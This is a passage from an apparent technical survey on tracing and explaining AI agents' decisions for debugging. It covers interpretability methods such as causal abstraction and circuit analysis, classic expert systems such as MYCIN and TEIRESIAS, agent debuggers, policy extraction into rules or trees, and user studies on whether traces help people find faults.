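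One way is to divide the possible gaps into 25 strips, each 4 cm wide. The tree needs 24 tests to separate the strips and one test of the crate's width in each strip, or 49 in total. The best threshold within a strip is its midpoint. The misclassified cases then form two triangles per strip, between the threshold and the diagonal. Each triangle has two sides of 0.02 and an area of 0.0002, so the 50 triangles cover 1% of the square, and the tree misclassifies 1% of evenly spread cases. In general, *n* strips take 2*n* − 1 tests and leave an error of 1/(4*n*). Reducing the error to 0.1% would take 499 tests.

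A single decision uses at most six of the 49 tests, so its trace is short, accurate and easy to read. For a gap of 49 cm and a crate of 49.5 cm, it might end like this: "The gap is at least 48 cm. The gap is under 52 cm. The crate is not over 50 cm. It fits." The crate does not fit, yet the tree carried out every test correctly, and the trace contains no comparison of the two widths. The engineer could lower the threshold in this strip to 49 cm. That would correct this decision, but the robot would then refuse to put the same crate through a gap of 51 cm.

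Sheh and Monteath do not even count such a tree as introspective with respect to these quantities. An engineer who builds an agent around a tree must therefore carefully choose what the tree can test. If the tree could test *y* − *x*, one test would be enough. Testing *y* − *x* amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees, and researchers do something similar when they look for steps in a network.

### Searching a network for named steps

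Researchers can start with an algorithm they understand and test whether the network behaves as if it carried out that algorithm's steps, instead of reading the activations one by one. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle from animal psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then compares the two results.

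They show a network with hand-picked weights that contains these steps almost literally. Two of its units compare the first pair. One computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the other *x*₂ − *x*₁, and both replace negative results with zero. The inputs 5 and 3 give 2 and 0, while two equal inputs give 0 and 0. So the first pair matches whenever both units output the same value, and an engineer could record that in a trace as a decision step.

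Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers trained a network on the same puzzle and found no groups of units that played these roles. The researchers did find the steps after rotating the axes of a layer, which means replacing the individual activations with weighted sums of them.

To check a candidate step, researchers use an interchange intervention. Suppose the network receives two stars, a sun and a moon, and answers "no" because only the first pair matches. The researchers take the activations that supposedly hold the result of the first comparison and overwrite them with those from another run, in which the first pair did not match. If these activations do hold that result, the network should now answer "yes", because both pairs now count as mismatched. The researchers repeat this for many inputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases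 in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

Several different algorithms can get a perfect score on the same network, so a perfect score does not show that the network uses a particular algorithm.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. These two methods give the same results through different intermediate steps, so an engineer would look for a fault in different places.

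One approach to explaining a trained network starts with circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to search almost exhaustively, and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

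They also worked in the reverse order, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions confirmed the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. Most of these explanations were incompatible with each other, because they named different steps or put the same steps in different places.

Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. These counts are underestimates, since the researchers skipped large circuits, as well as interpretations in which several units together form one gate.

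The earlier argument about post-hoc explanations was that many accounts fit an agent's behaviour but only one matches its internal process. Here the researchers had complete access to the network's internals, and their tests still did not narrow the accounts to one. Only the arithmetic itself, which is the execution dump, is beyond dispute.

But XOR is an extreme case. Apart from the noise the researchers added, it has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They acknowledge that these networks are far from a large language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should explain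 why.

### The same question in language models

Later work found several valid circuits in real language models too, though the differences between them may matter less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 75 circuits extracted from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits extracted with rare words looked different from those extracted with common words, but each kind also worked on the other kind's words. In all models but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

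To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found separate circuits for the two rules. So when two people extract different circuits from one model, the circuits may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. However, the different circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable.

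Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. The three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Scar. Giving the 12 neurons the activations they had for the first half of the question usually made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". This happened in 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the change alone. An engineer who had found only one of these subsets would have thought it was where the model made its decision.

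Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after looking at some of the data and calls the finding exploratory. If the finding holds up, such alternatives probably exist in the warehouse case too, because the label network was nearly undecided between Dock 3 and Dock 8.

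*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also offers a mathematical argument that large networks should have several circuits for one task. Its reasoning is that the number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that some very different ones must add up to almost the same result. The tiny difference between their results does not change the network's answer unless two answers are nearly tied.

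Retraining may also change how the label network reaches its answers, so an explanation that is correct for version 100 may not apply to version 101. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of units that carried the running result had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

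### Matching any algorithm to any network

Rotation is a mild way to rearrange activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible mapping between the activations and the steps of an algorithm, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network, under five assumptions:

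- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as with texts.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the proof works because such a mapping can act as a lookup table. Every input produces a unique pattern of activations, so the mapping can identify the input from the pattern, look up what the algorithm would have computed, and set new activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The mapping therefore supplies the algorithm's steps, while the network provides little more than a label for each input.

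Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that could not do the task. In one test, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model has to supply the receiver's name. An intermediate step in the algorithm recorded which of the two was the giver. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm reached an accuracy of 100% even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

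The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. For one algorithm in another task, accuracy stayed around 50% with every mapping the researchers tried. The mapping for the giver and the receiver failed when they tested it on new names. Sutter and colleagues take this failure as a sign that researchers should judge an explanation partly by whether it also works on new inputs.

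One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which compute weighted sums. In the same experiments, these mappings came close to a perfect score only when the model had finished training, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. This makes them seem more trustworthy, but the researchers say they cannot justify that impression formally. A linear mapping will also miss any step that the network stores in a more complicated form.

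Linear mappings can also find steps that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron outputs −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and no other unit uses its output. A different direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

A linear mapping can treat the diagonal between the gender neuron and the verb direction as a single step. Suppose the verb direction is −0.5 for "is" and +0.5 for "are". If a researcher copies the diagonal value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the gender neuron moves from −1 to 0, halfway to its value in the first sentence. Because the move is diagonal, the verb direction also rises from −0.5 to +0.5, which changes the verb from "is" to "are". Gender then appears to determine the verb, although the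 gender neuron doesn't influence anything.

The researchers also found such false steps in real models, on grammar and two-digit addition tasks. In the imaginary case, anyone can expose the false step by changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence itself, since the model will still write "is". An engineer is more likely to be misled when they don't know which connections to expect.

### Levels of description in ordinary software

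One reply is that people also choose the level at which they explain ordinary software, and nobody thinks a program is mysterious because it has several descriptions. An engineer debugging the warehouse planner talks about destinations and aisles, not processor voltages. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a training program, which someone can truthfully describe as gradient descent, more precisely as Adam (a particular version of gradient descent), or more precisely still as Adam with a certain step size.

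This answers the complaint that a network has no single level at which to explain it well, but it is less convincing as a reply to Méloux and colleagues, who kept the level fixed. "Gradient descent" and "Adam" can both be true of one program because one is a more detailed version of the other, whereas two different sets of logic gates for the same units can't be combined in this way.

Ordinary software also comes with a link between the levels. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can save a table of each named variable's location in memory. A trained network has no such table, so researchers have to infer one. Interventions alone may not be enough to do that. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where each of the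 algorithm's variables is in the network.

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem that any algorithm fits any network. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation if the rules for matching the two are loose enough. They are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all those algorithms, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should help people predict what the system will do in unobserved situations.

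For example, a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs should also solve it with arrows. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which steps found by linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar variants of a task. The lookup table fails this kind of test, as it did with the new names.

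### Explanations that are useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that an explanation is not unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If people can use an explanation to predict and control what a network does, they may not need to know whether it is the only one.

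This fits the engineer's situation fairly well. One explanation of event 2 might be that the network mistook the strap for the edge of the digit, and another that it never used the left half of the digit. If both imply that training on more photographs of strapped 8s will fix the fault, the engineer can go ahead without choosing between them. They lead to different predictions for an 8 whose left half is hidden by a shadow, so a photograph of one would help to decide between them if necessary.

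The argument is weaker when someone has to name the cause. An insurer or a court may want to know whether the fault was in the training data or the camera, and an analyst who could defend several answers shouldn't present one of them as the finding. An explanation also has to predict what happens when the input changes or when the engineer makes a repair. Predicting what happens when researchers overwrite activations isn't enough, because an explanation with false steps, like the gender neuron, can do that too.

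### What theory cannot settle about trained models

These results show that we cannot assume a trained network has decision steps, and that a perfect score on an intervention test does not prove that someone has found them. They do not show that trained networks lack such steps. A particular model may still have an internal event that means "the label is unreadable", in one clear direction, for every photograph it processes.

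Some evidence suggests that training creates such structure. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, increasingly simple mappings were enough as training went on, which would have no obvious reason if the steps came entirely from the mapping. Researchers have also found meaningful features in large language models and connected them into graphs, but only experiments can show how much of a decision these graphs cover.

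Researchers also have not settled in what form real models store their steps. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a causal step in a form that linear methods cannot capture, although small networks sometimes do. That year, Sutter and colleagues saw strong evidence that networks encode some concepts in such a form. If the faulty step is stored this way, an engineer who uses only linear methods could search the right layer and miss it.

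## Agents built so that their decisions can be traced

An engineer can build an agent out of decision steps, as programmers have done since the 1970s, rather than search a trained network for them. These systems show that a full, readable trace is possible. They also show that the work of writing the steps down is often a bigger burden than the computing time.

### MYCIN and TEIRESIAS

MYCIN was a medical program that identified the bacteria behind an infection and recommended antibiotics. It worked backwards through its several hundred if-then rules. To identify a bacterium, it looked up the rules with conclusions about its identity and tested their conditions. If a condition was unresolved, it looked for rules that could settle it, and it prompted the doctor for facts that no rule could supply.

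A doctor who wanted to know why MYCIN was asking a question could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that depended on the first rule's conclusion, and so on up the chain. HOW traced a conclusion back down to the rules and facts behind it. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) reports that this facility grew out of a debugging aid that only printed the current rule in English. A later extension could also explain why MYCIN had not done something, such as use rule 189 for a certain organism.

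Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program that used MYCIN's trace to help a medical expert find and correct a fault without any programming. In the printed session, MYCIN has just named two likely bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The session then goes as follows:

1. The expert rejects *Pseudomonas* and names two bacteria that MYCIN should have listed, a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus*.
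2. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong answer and displays the rule that produced it, rule 184. This rule gives weak support (0.3) to *Pseudomonas* if the bacterium is a rod with certain laboratory properties and its category is unknown.
3. The expert accepts the rule but says that it should not have fired, because the category should have been known. It was Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.
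4. TEIRESIAS looks for rules that could have established this category and finds two, rules 116 and 50. It marks the condition that stopped each one. Rule 50, for example, applies only to infections that patients acquire in hospital.
5. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have fired, so a rule must be missing.
6. The expert types a new rule, number 383, which infers the category from the type of infection and the place where the sample came from. TEIRESIAS misreads the sentence at first, and the expert corrects the reading. TEIRESIAS then suggests another condition, about how the bacterium entered the body, because similar rules usually have one.
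7. TEIRESIAS reruns the case with the saved answers. *Pseudomonas* disappears, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* appear, because another rule needed the category and can now fire.

The fault in this session was a missing rule, which can't leave an event in the trace. The expert could find it only because TEIRESIAS could also access the rules that MYCIN had tried without success.

TEIRESIAS also stored the new rule's author, its date, the patient who prompted it and the expert's reason for adding it. Davis explains that MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by old rules that seemed to make little sense. The stored reason gives a later engineer some of the rule's history, which a trained network's weights don't record.

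The session is a demonstration, not a test, since Davis created the fault by deleting a single rule and also played the expert. He says that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of building a system, when the problem may be only one or a few missing rules. He also assumes that the program that applies the rules has no faults. Rerunning the case showed that the new rule worked for this patient, but Davis had no complete way to find out how a new rule affects the rest of the knowledge base.

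The approach also needs experts who can state what they know. Davis recommends it for tasks with distinct principles that people can specify, such as medical or financial advice, but not for the parts of recognizing speech or scenes that depend on processing raw signals. Reading a label from a photograph, as the warehouse robot does, also depends on processing raw signals.

### The reasons behind the rules

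William Clancey found another gap when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under seven. As Southwick recounts, Clancey pointed out that the rule omits its justification, which is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth. MYCIN could display the rule and report that it had fired, but the trace could not include the reason for the rule because nobody had put it into the system.

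This matters for repair as well as for teaching, because a person can't judge whether a decision step is right without knowing what it is for. If a typing error had changed "seven" to "seventeen" in the rule, the trace would accurately show that MYCIN withheld the drug from a patient of 15 because of the rule. A doctor who knows about the teeth could see that the age is wrong, but an engineer with only the trace couldn't.

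Rules can also leave a strategy unstated. The order in which a programmer writes them affects which questions the program asks first, but no rule gives the reason for that order. Clancey's later system, NEOMYCIN, stored its diagnostic strategy separately, so it could explain that it was asking about a recent hospital stay in order to review the patient's medical history.

William Swartout tried to preserve the reasons behind a program's advice by having another system, XPLAIN, write the program. XPLAIN worked from a model of the medical facts, including which conditions cause which others, and a set of general principles for treatment. It recorded which facts and principles led to each part of the program. Swartout's main example was digitalis, a heart drug that can disturb the heartbeat if the dose is too high. When the advice program asked about calcium in the blood, it could explain that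 high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous rhythm more likely, so it would lower the dose if calcium was high. A doctor who doubted the lower dose could then check the claim about calcium separately from the principle for setting doses. This approach required someone to write out the medical model before the program could give any advice.

Michael Wick and William Thompson drew a different conclusion from the same complaints. In their 1992 paper on a system called REX, they argued that a human expert explaining a conclusion to a client usually builds a new, more direct argument from the evidence instead of retelling every step and dead end. The new argument sometimes includes facts that played no part in reaching the conclusion. REX did this for expert systems by taking some of the data and conclusions from the original program and using its own knowledge to construct a path between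 them. Wick and Thompson meant these reconstructive explanations for end users and thought that designers still needed the trace.

The TEIRESIAS session shows why designers need a trace of the actual decision. A reconstructed explanation of the wrong diagnosis might have been that *Pseudomonas* is a rod with the observed laboratory properties. This is true and easy to follow, but it omits the condition "category unknown", which led the expert to the missing rule.

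### Rewinding a belief-desire-intention agent

MYCIN answered questions about one patient at a time while nothing around it changed. A robot or a game character has to act while its surroundings change, and rerunning it may not reproduce the failure. Programmers can write such agents in terms of beliefs (what the agent takes to be true), desires or goals (what it should bring about) and intentions (what it has committed itself to doing). They write rules such as "if the goal is to hold a block and the agent believes it is at the block, pick it up". The agent runs in cycles, each time taking in new information, updating its beliefs and goals, and choosing an action.

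Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, added a tracer to GOAL, a language for programming cognitive agents. Omniscient debugging records a run so that a programmer can move backwards or forwards to any moment in it. The tracer logs changes in what the agent perceives, the messages it receives, every change to its beliefs and goals, and the program's position in the source code.

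To rebuild an earlier state, the debugger starts from the present one and undoes the logged changes in reverse order. Suppose the warehouse robot ran such a program and, on arrival, replaced the belief "I am in the aisle" with "I am at Dock 3". To go back past that moment, the debugger removes the second belief and restores the first. The log has to contain actual changes, not just commands, because a program may tell the agent to add a belief it already has. That command changes nothing, so a debugger that tried to undo it would wrongly delete the belief.

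The researchers measured the overhead by running a team of four agents in the fast-moving video game Unreal Tournament 3. The table gives team totals for one minute, averaged over ten runs for each method.

| What the tracer recorded | Agent cycles | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | – |
| Perceptions and messages | 3,266 | 8 MB |
| The same, plus changes to beliefs and goals | 2,974 | 16 MB |
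| The same, plus source-code locations | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| A full copy of every state | 316 | 1,560 MB |

With the recommended tracer, which logs changes, the agents completed about 10% fewer cycles than without any tracing. Saving every state in full reduced their cycles by 90% and took 74 times as much space. Recording only perceptions and messages added almost no overhead, but the debugger then had to rerun the agent to reach an earlier state, and the rerun could go differently if the agent made random choices. Using the logged changes, the debugger could rewind a whole minute in about half a second.

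Koeman and colleagues list earlier omniscient debuggers for ordinary languages such as Java that slowed programs down by a factor of 2 to 300. Those tools have to record many small operations, while an agent program makes far fewer changes to its beliefs and goals. So when an agent consists of decision steps, recording its trace slows it down less, and the trace is easier to read.

A tracer that slows an agent might change its behaviour and hide the failures it should capture. The researchers checked this with programs that students had written for robots that collect coloured blocks. They listed each program's failures and counted the runs needed to see them all again. The 42 programs with several agents needed 11 runs on average, and a few needed up to 300. The averages exclude a few extreme cases that took more than 500 runs. Tracing did not significantly change the number of runs needed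 (*p* = 0.43), and every listed failure recurred with the tracer on. This does not rule out small effects, but the run counts show how long a programmer without a trace might have to wait for a failure to recur.

In the worked example, an agent had the goal of holding a block but stood at the block and never picked it up. The programmer filtered the trace for moments when the agent had this goal and believed it was at the block, jumped to one of them, and stepped through the code from there. The agent's rules were in the wrong order, so the rule for picking up the block never ran.

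### Adding "why" questions

A programmer using this debugger still has to know which moment to look at. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues moved the tracer to another agent language, Gwendolen, and added a program that searches the trace for reasons. A user can ask why the agent performed an action, held a belief or had a goal.

To explain an action, the program finds the most recent event in which the agent selected a plan containing that action. It then looks for the belief that made the plan applicable and the event that called for a plan. When one of the example robots lifts a piece of rubble, the explanation includes its belief that it is at position (5, 5). The user can click on that belief to ask where it came from. An agent may work on several intentions in turn, so each one has a number to keep the program from treating a step in one as the reason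 for a step in another.

The researchers call this a prototype and report no formal evaluation or measurement of overhead. The developers of a drone program for inspecting oil rigs looked at some of its answers and thought their users would find them helpful. The prototype can't answer "why not" questions, the kind the expert in the TEIRESIAS session needed to find the missing rule.

Traces in both languages record the agent that acts, and people wrote all the rules in those traces. A chain of reasons ends when it reaches a perception, so if the warehouse robot ran such a program, its trace would still stop at the label network.

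### How Soar keeps the reasons for a learned rule

Agents that learn are harder to trace because nobody wrote the rules they end up with. Soar, an agent architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, avoids part of the problem by deriving new rules from reasoning the agent has already done in explicit steps.

Suppose a warehouse robot built in Soar has to choose between two aisles, and none of its rules favours either. This is called an impasse. The agent sets up a separate problem of which aisle to take and works on it with its other rules. It might simulate driving down each aisle and find that a pallet blocks the east one. It then returns a preference for the west aisle to the original problem.

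Soar now learns a rule from this episode, in a process called chunking. It uses a kind of backward slicing to trace the result to facts that preceded the impasse, so the rule omits a battery reading that played no part in the result. Soar then replaces particular objects with variables where the reasoning allows it. The new rule might be: "If one aisle is blocked and another is free, prefer the free one." The next time, the agent applies the rule at once and doesn't reach an impasse.

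Current versions of Soar can record this process if the programmer turns the feature on. A programmer who finds a bad learned rule can then look up which earlier rules and facts each of its conditions came from. For instance, if the robot avoids aisles that are only partly blocked, the programmer may trace the learned rule to a hand-written rule that treats any object on the floor as an obstacle. If the programmer corrected only the learned rule, the robot could learn it again from the hand-written one.

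The trace records the agent that acts, because the learned rules themselves control it. Soar's developers have long known that some learned rules can slow the agent down. Their conditions can match the situation in a great many ways, and checking them can take longer than the reasoning the rules replaced. Chunking also compiles only reasoning that the agent's existing rules already make possible, so it would not teach the robot to tell a 3 from an 8 in a photograph.

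### VIPER's copies of a network

If an agent has to learn from trial and error, another approach is to train a neural network first and then replace it with a readable model. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that turns a network's policy into a decision tree.

A tree trained only on recordings of the network will make small mistakes, which lead it into situations the network never got into, where it has no examples to follow. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the agent for a while, records what the network would have done in each situation that came up, adds these decisions to the examples, and trains a new tree. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

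VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake would be expensive. It needs a network that estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action *a* in a situation *s*, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it. The weight of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action:

weight(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

In an open hall, turning left might be worth 10 and turning right 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. Next to a staircase, the values might be 10 and −50, which gives a weight of 60. VIPER is then 600 times as likely to pick the staircase as a training example, so the few tests in a small tree are used mainly for situations where a wrong action does the most harm.

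Bastani and his colleagues tried this on a version of the video game Pong, a toy version of the same game, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. In all three, the tree performed as well as the network, and they could prove certain properties of the trees, for example that the toy game's tree never loses. But these trees worked with a few meaningful numbers, such as the position of the ball, rather than raw images.

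A network and its decision tree can perform equally well but make different decisions. For example, the network may steer left around a pillar where the tree would steer right, with the same reward. If the network later hits the pillar, the tree's readable explanation describes a decision that the network did not make. As long as the network controls the robot, an explanation from the tree is post-hoc, however good the tree is. If the engineer replaces the network with the tree, the tree gives an exact trace of the robot's decisions. The tree may still be hard to understand if it has hundreds of branches or has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of rules.

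### LEGIBLE's partial repairs

Engineers who don't want to replace a whole network can extract rules that cover only some of its decisions, and use those rules to find and correct mistakes. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. They tested their method, LEGIBLE, on six levels of Pac-Man and five simulated driving tasks.

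LEGIBLE first records the network in 600 games or drives and derives rules about what it does and avoids. It keeps only rules that are right at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of cases. One rule from Pac-Man was, in words, "do not go north if there is a wall to the north and no food that way".

People then supply knowledge about the task. In Pac-Man, a rule that is good for north should also be good for east, south and west, so LEGIBLE rotates each rule to produce the other three. In the driving tasks, it swaps left and right, or one neighbouring car for another. LEGIBLE then forces the agent to obey the extended rules and measures the reward. If the reward rises significantly, the network had probably learned the right behaviour in one situation and failed to carry it over to similar ones. This happened with the rule about walls in two of the levels, where the networks had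 learned related rules for other directions, but with extra conditions that made them apply less often.

In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness of this kind, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rule sets. In the driving tasks, random rules exposed more weaknesses than LEGIBLE in three of the five, possibly because the human-supplied symmetries did not fit those tasks well. Some of the successes may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested around 100 rule sets for most policies at the 5% significance level, so a few useless ones could pass.

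LEGIBLE makes the repair by combining rule sets that helped individually, keeping each addition only if it increases the reward further. The table shows the average reward in four of the 11 tasks. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Original network | Network trained twice as long | Network with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,591 | 1,552 | 2,014 |
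| Driving, fast highway | 48 | 74 | 194 |
| Driving, intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules increased the average reward in every task by more than extra training did. The largest gain was on the fast highway, where the reward rose to about four times its original level. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites LEGIBLE as a demonstration that diagnosis and repair can work together in reinforcement learning, but notes that it did not compare different explanation methods.

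The repaired agent combines rules with a network. When the rules call for exactly one action, the agent takes it, and a record of the rules gives the true reason. Otherwise, the rules can only forbid actions, and the network chooses among the rest. The trace then shows which actions the rules forbade, but not why the network chose the one it did. The repair also does not reveal what in the network caused the original mistake, because the rules override the network's choice without changing its weights.

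Extracted rules can also help diagnose a fault when they can't be used to repair it. Tappler and colleagues noticed that Pac-Man agents trained with another learning method, PPO, recklessly ran into ghosts, which are deadly except for a short time after Pac-Man eats a special capsule. On the small level, ghost-related features appeared about as often in the PPO agents' rules as in the other agents' rules. But the share for features that show whether a ghost is harmless was only 0.21, compared with 0.60 for the other agents. This suggests that the PPO agents had learned to chase ghosts without paying enough attention to whether it was safe. Forcing agents to obey rules does not work well with PPO, however, so an engineer would have to change the training instead.

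### Policies learned in readable form

A readable policy, such as a decision tree, can be trained directly instead of being derived from a network. This is difficult because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, each in the direction that increases the reward. If a tree tests whether a ledge is lower than 15 centimetres, moving the threshold to 15.01 will almost never change a decision, so the reward gives no indication of which way to move it.

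SYMPOL, a method that Sascha Marton and colleagues presented in 2025, makes decisions with an ordinary tree but calculates the adjustments during training as if the tree's tests were gradual. The same tree learns and acts, so nothing is lost in copying and there is no doubt about whether the trace is faithful. In the researchers' experiments, SYMPOL did better overall than other ways of obtaining small trees, including copying them from a network. It came close to a neural network on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but did far worse at landing a simulated spacecraft, so agents trained this way may perform worse on harder tasks.

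NUDGE, a 2023 method by Quentin Delfosse and colleagues, uses weighted logical rules instead of a tree. One rule might be to jump if an enemy is close. A trained network helps select promising rules, and reinforcement learning then sets their weights. The finished agent acts on these rules, so an engineer can see which of them decided a particular move. In the researchers' tests on games with a few distinct objects, these agents outperformed purely neural ones, which shows that making an agent readable does not always reduce its performance.

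NUDGE needs a list of the objects in the scene and a vocabulary of concepts, such as "close", to build its rules. If the vocabulary has no word for a torn label, the agent can't learn a rule about torn labels, and an engineer who reads the trace for a misdelivered crate won't find any mention of a torn label.

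## Experiments on whether traces help people and software find faults

A readable trace is worth keeping only if it helps people find faults faster or more often. To test this, researchers can give two groups the same faulty program or agent, give only one group the trace, and count how many people in each group find the fault. They often plant, or "seed", the fault so that they know the right answer. Few experiments isolate the trace's effect this cleanly. Some vary the procedure people follow while reading the trace, and others show people what an agent did but none of its internal events.

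### The Whyline for ordinary programs

Tracing has brought large gains in debugging ordinary software. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (Ko and Myers, 2010) describes the Whyline, a debugger that records a program's run. The programmer clicks on something in the output and picks from a list of "why did" and "why didn't" questions about it. For a "why did" question, the Whyline slices the trace back from that output and shows the events that led to it.

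In their example, a painting program of about 500 lines draws strokes in the wrong colour. Programmers with a standard development tool took a median of 10 minutes to find the fault, and the slowest took 38. Most of them searched the code for the word "color", which produced 62 matches in nine files. A Whyline user clicks on a stroke and asks why it has that colour. The answer leads to the line that mixes the colour, where the program takes the blue value from the green slider. People with the Whyline took half as long. The program's developers had introduced the fault by accident, and the researchers left it in.

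Across two debugging tasks, programmers with the Whyline were three times as successful and twice as fast as those with breakpoint debuggers, which pause a program at a chosen line to let the programmer inspect its variables. The comparison group could also see internal events, but they had to guess where to look. Ko and Myers had found earlier that programmers' first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time. So the Whyline's benefit may come as much from letting programmers start at the visible failure as from giving them a complete record.

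The Whyline's answers are tracing explanations, and people can read them because a programmer had written separate steps for the sliders and the colour.

### Reviewing a game-playing agent's search tree

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested how well people could find faults in a partly learned agent with readable internal events. The agent plays a strategy game based on StarCraft II, in which two sides buy soldiers and try to destroy each other's bases. One neural network ranks the possible purchases, another predicts the next state of the game, and a third estimates who will win from there. The agent combines their outputs in a search tree that looks two rounds ahead. The display showed five of the 20 purchases the agent had searched, with the predicted states and chances of winning, so participants saw part of a real trace.

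The researchers collected ten faults that the networks had produced on their own and exaggerated those that were hard to notice. In one fault, the agent predicted that its opponent would gain two "immortals", a type of soldier, although the opponent had only one building that makes them and each building makes one per round.

All 65 participants knew this kind of game, and none had taken an AI course. They all saw the same tree, but the 33 in the test group also followed an after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed to assess people's decisions. They had to state what the agent had done, why they thought it had done that, and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

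| Average per participant | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

Khanna and colleagues write that the review made people almost six times as likely to find a particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which is higher than the ratio of the probabilities. The average share of faults found was about three times as high with the review as without it.

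Because both groups had the tree, this experiment doesn't show how people would have done without a trace. It does show that people can miss most faults even with a readable trace, since they missed 92% without the review and 77% with it. The tree also doesn't show what in the training made the network predict two immortals.

### Tools that show only behaviour

Other tools help people study an agent from outside. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) lets users search recordings of a simulated car on a motorway for clips, which contain no internal events. A user might ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4.

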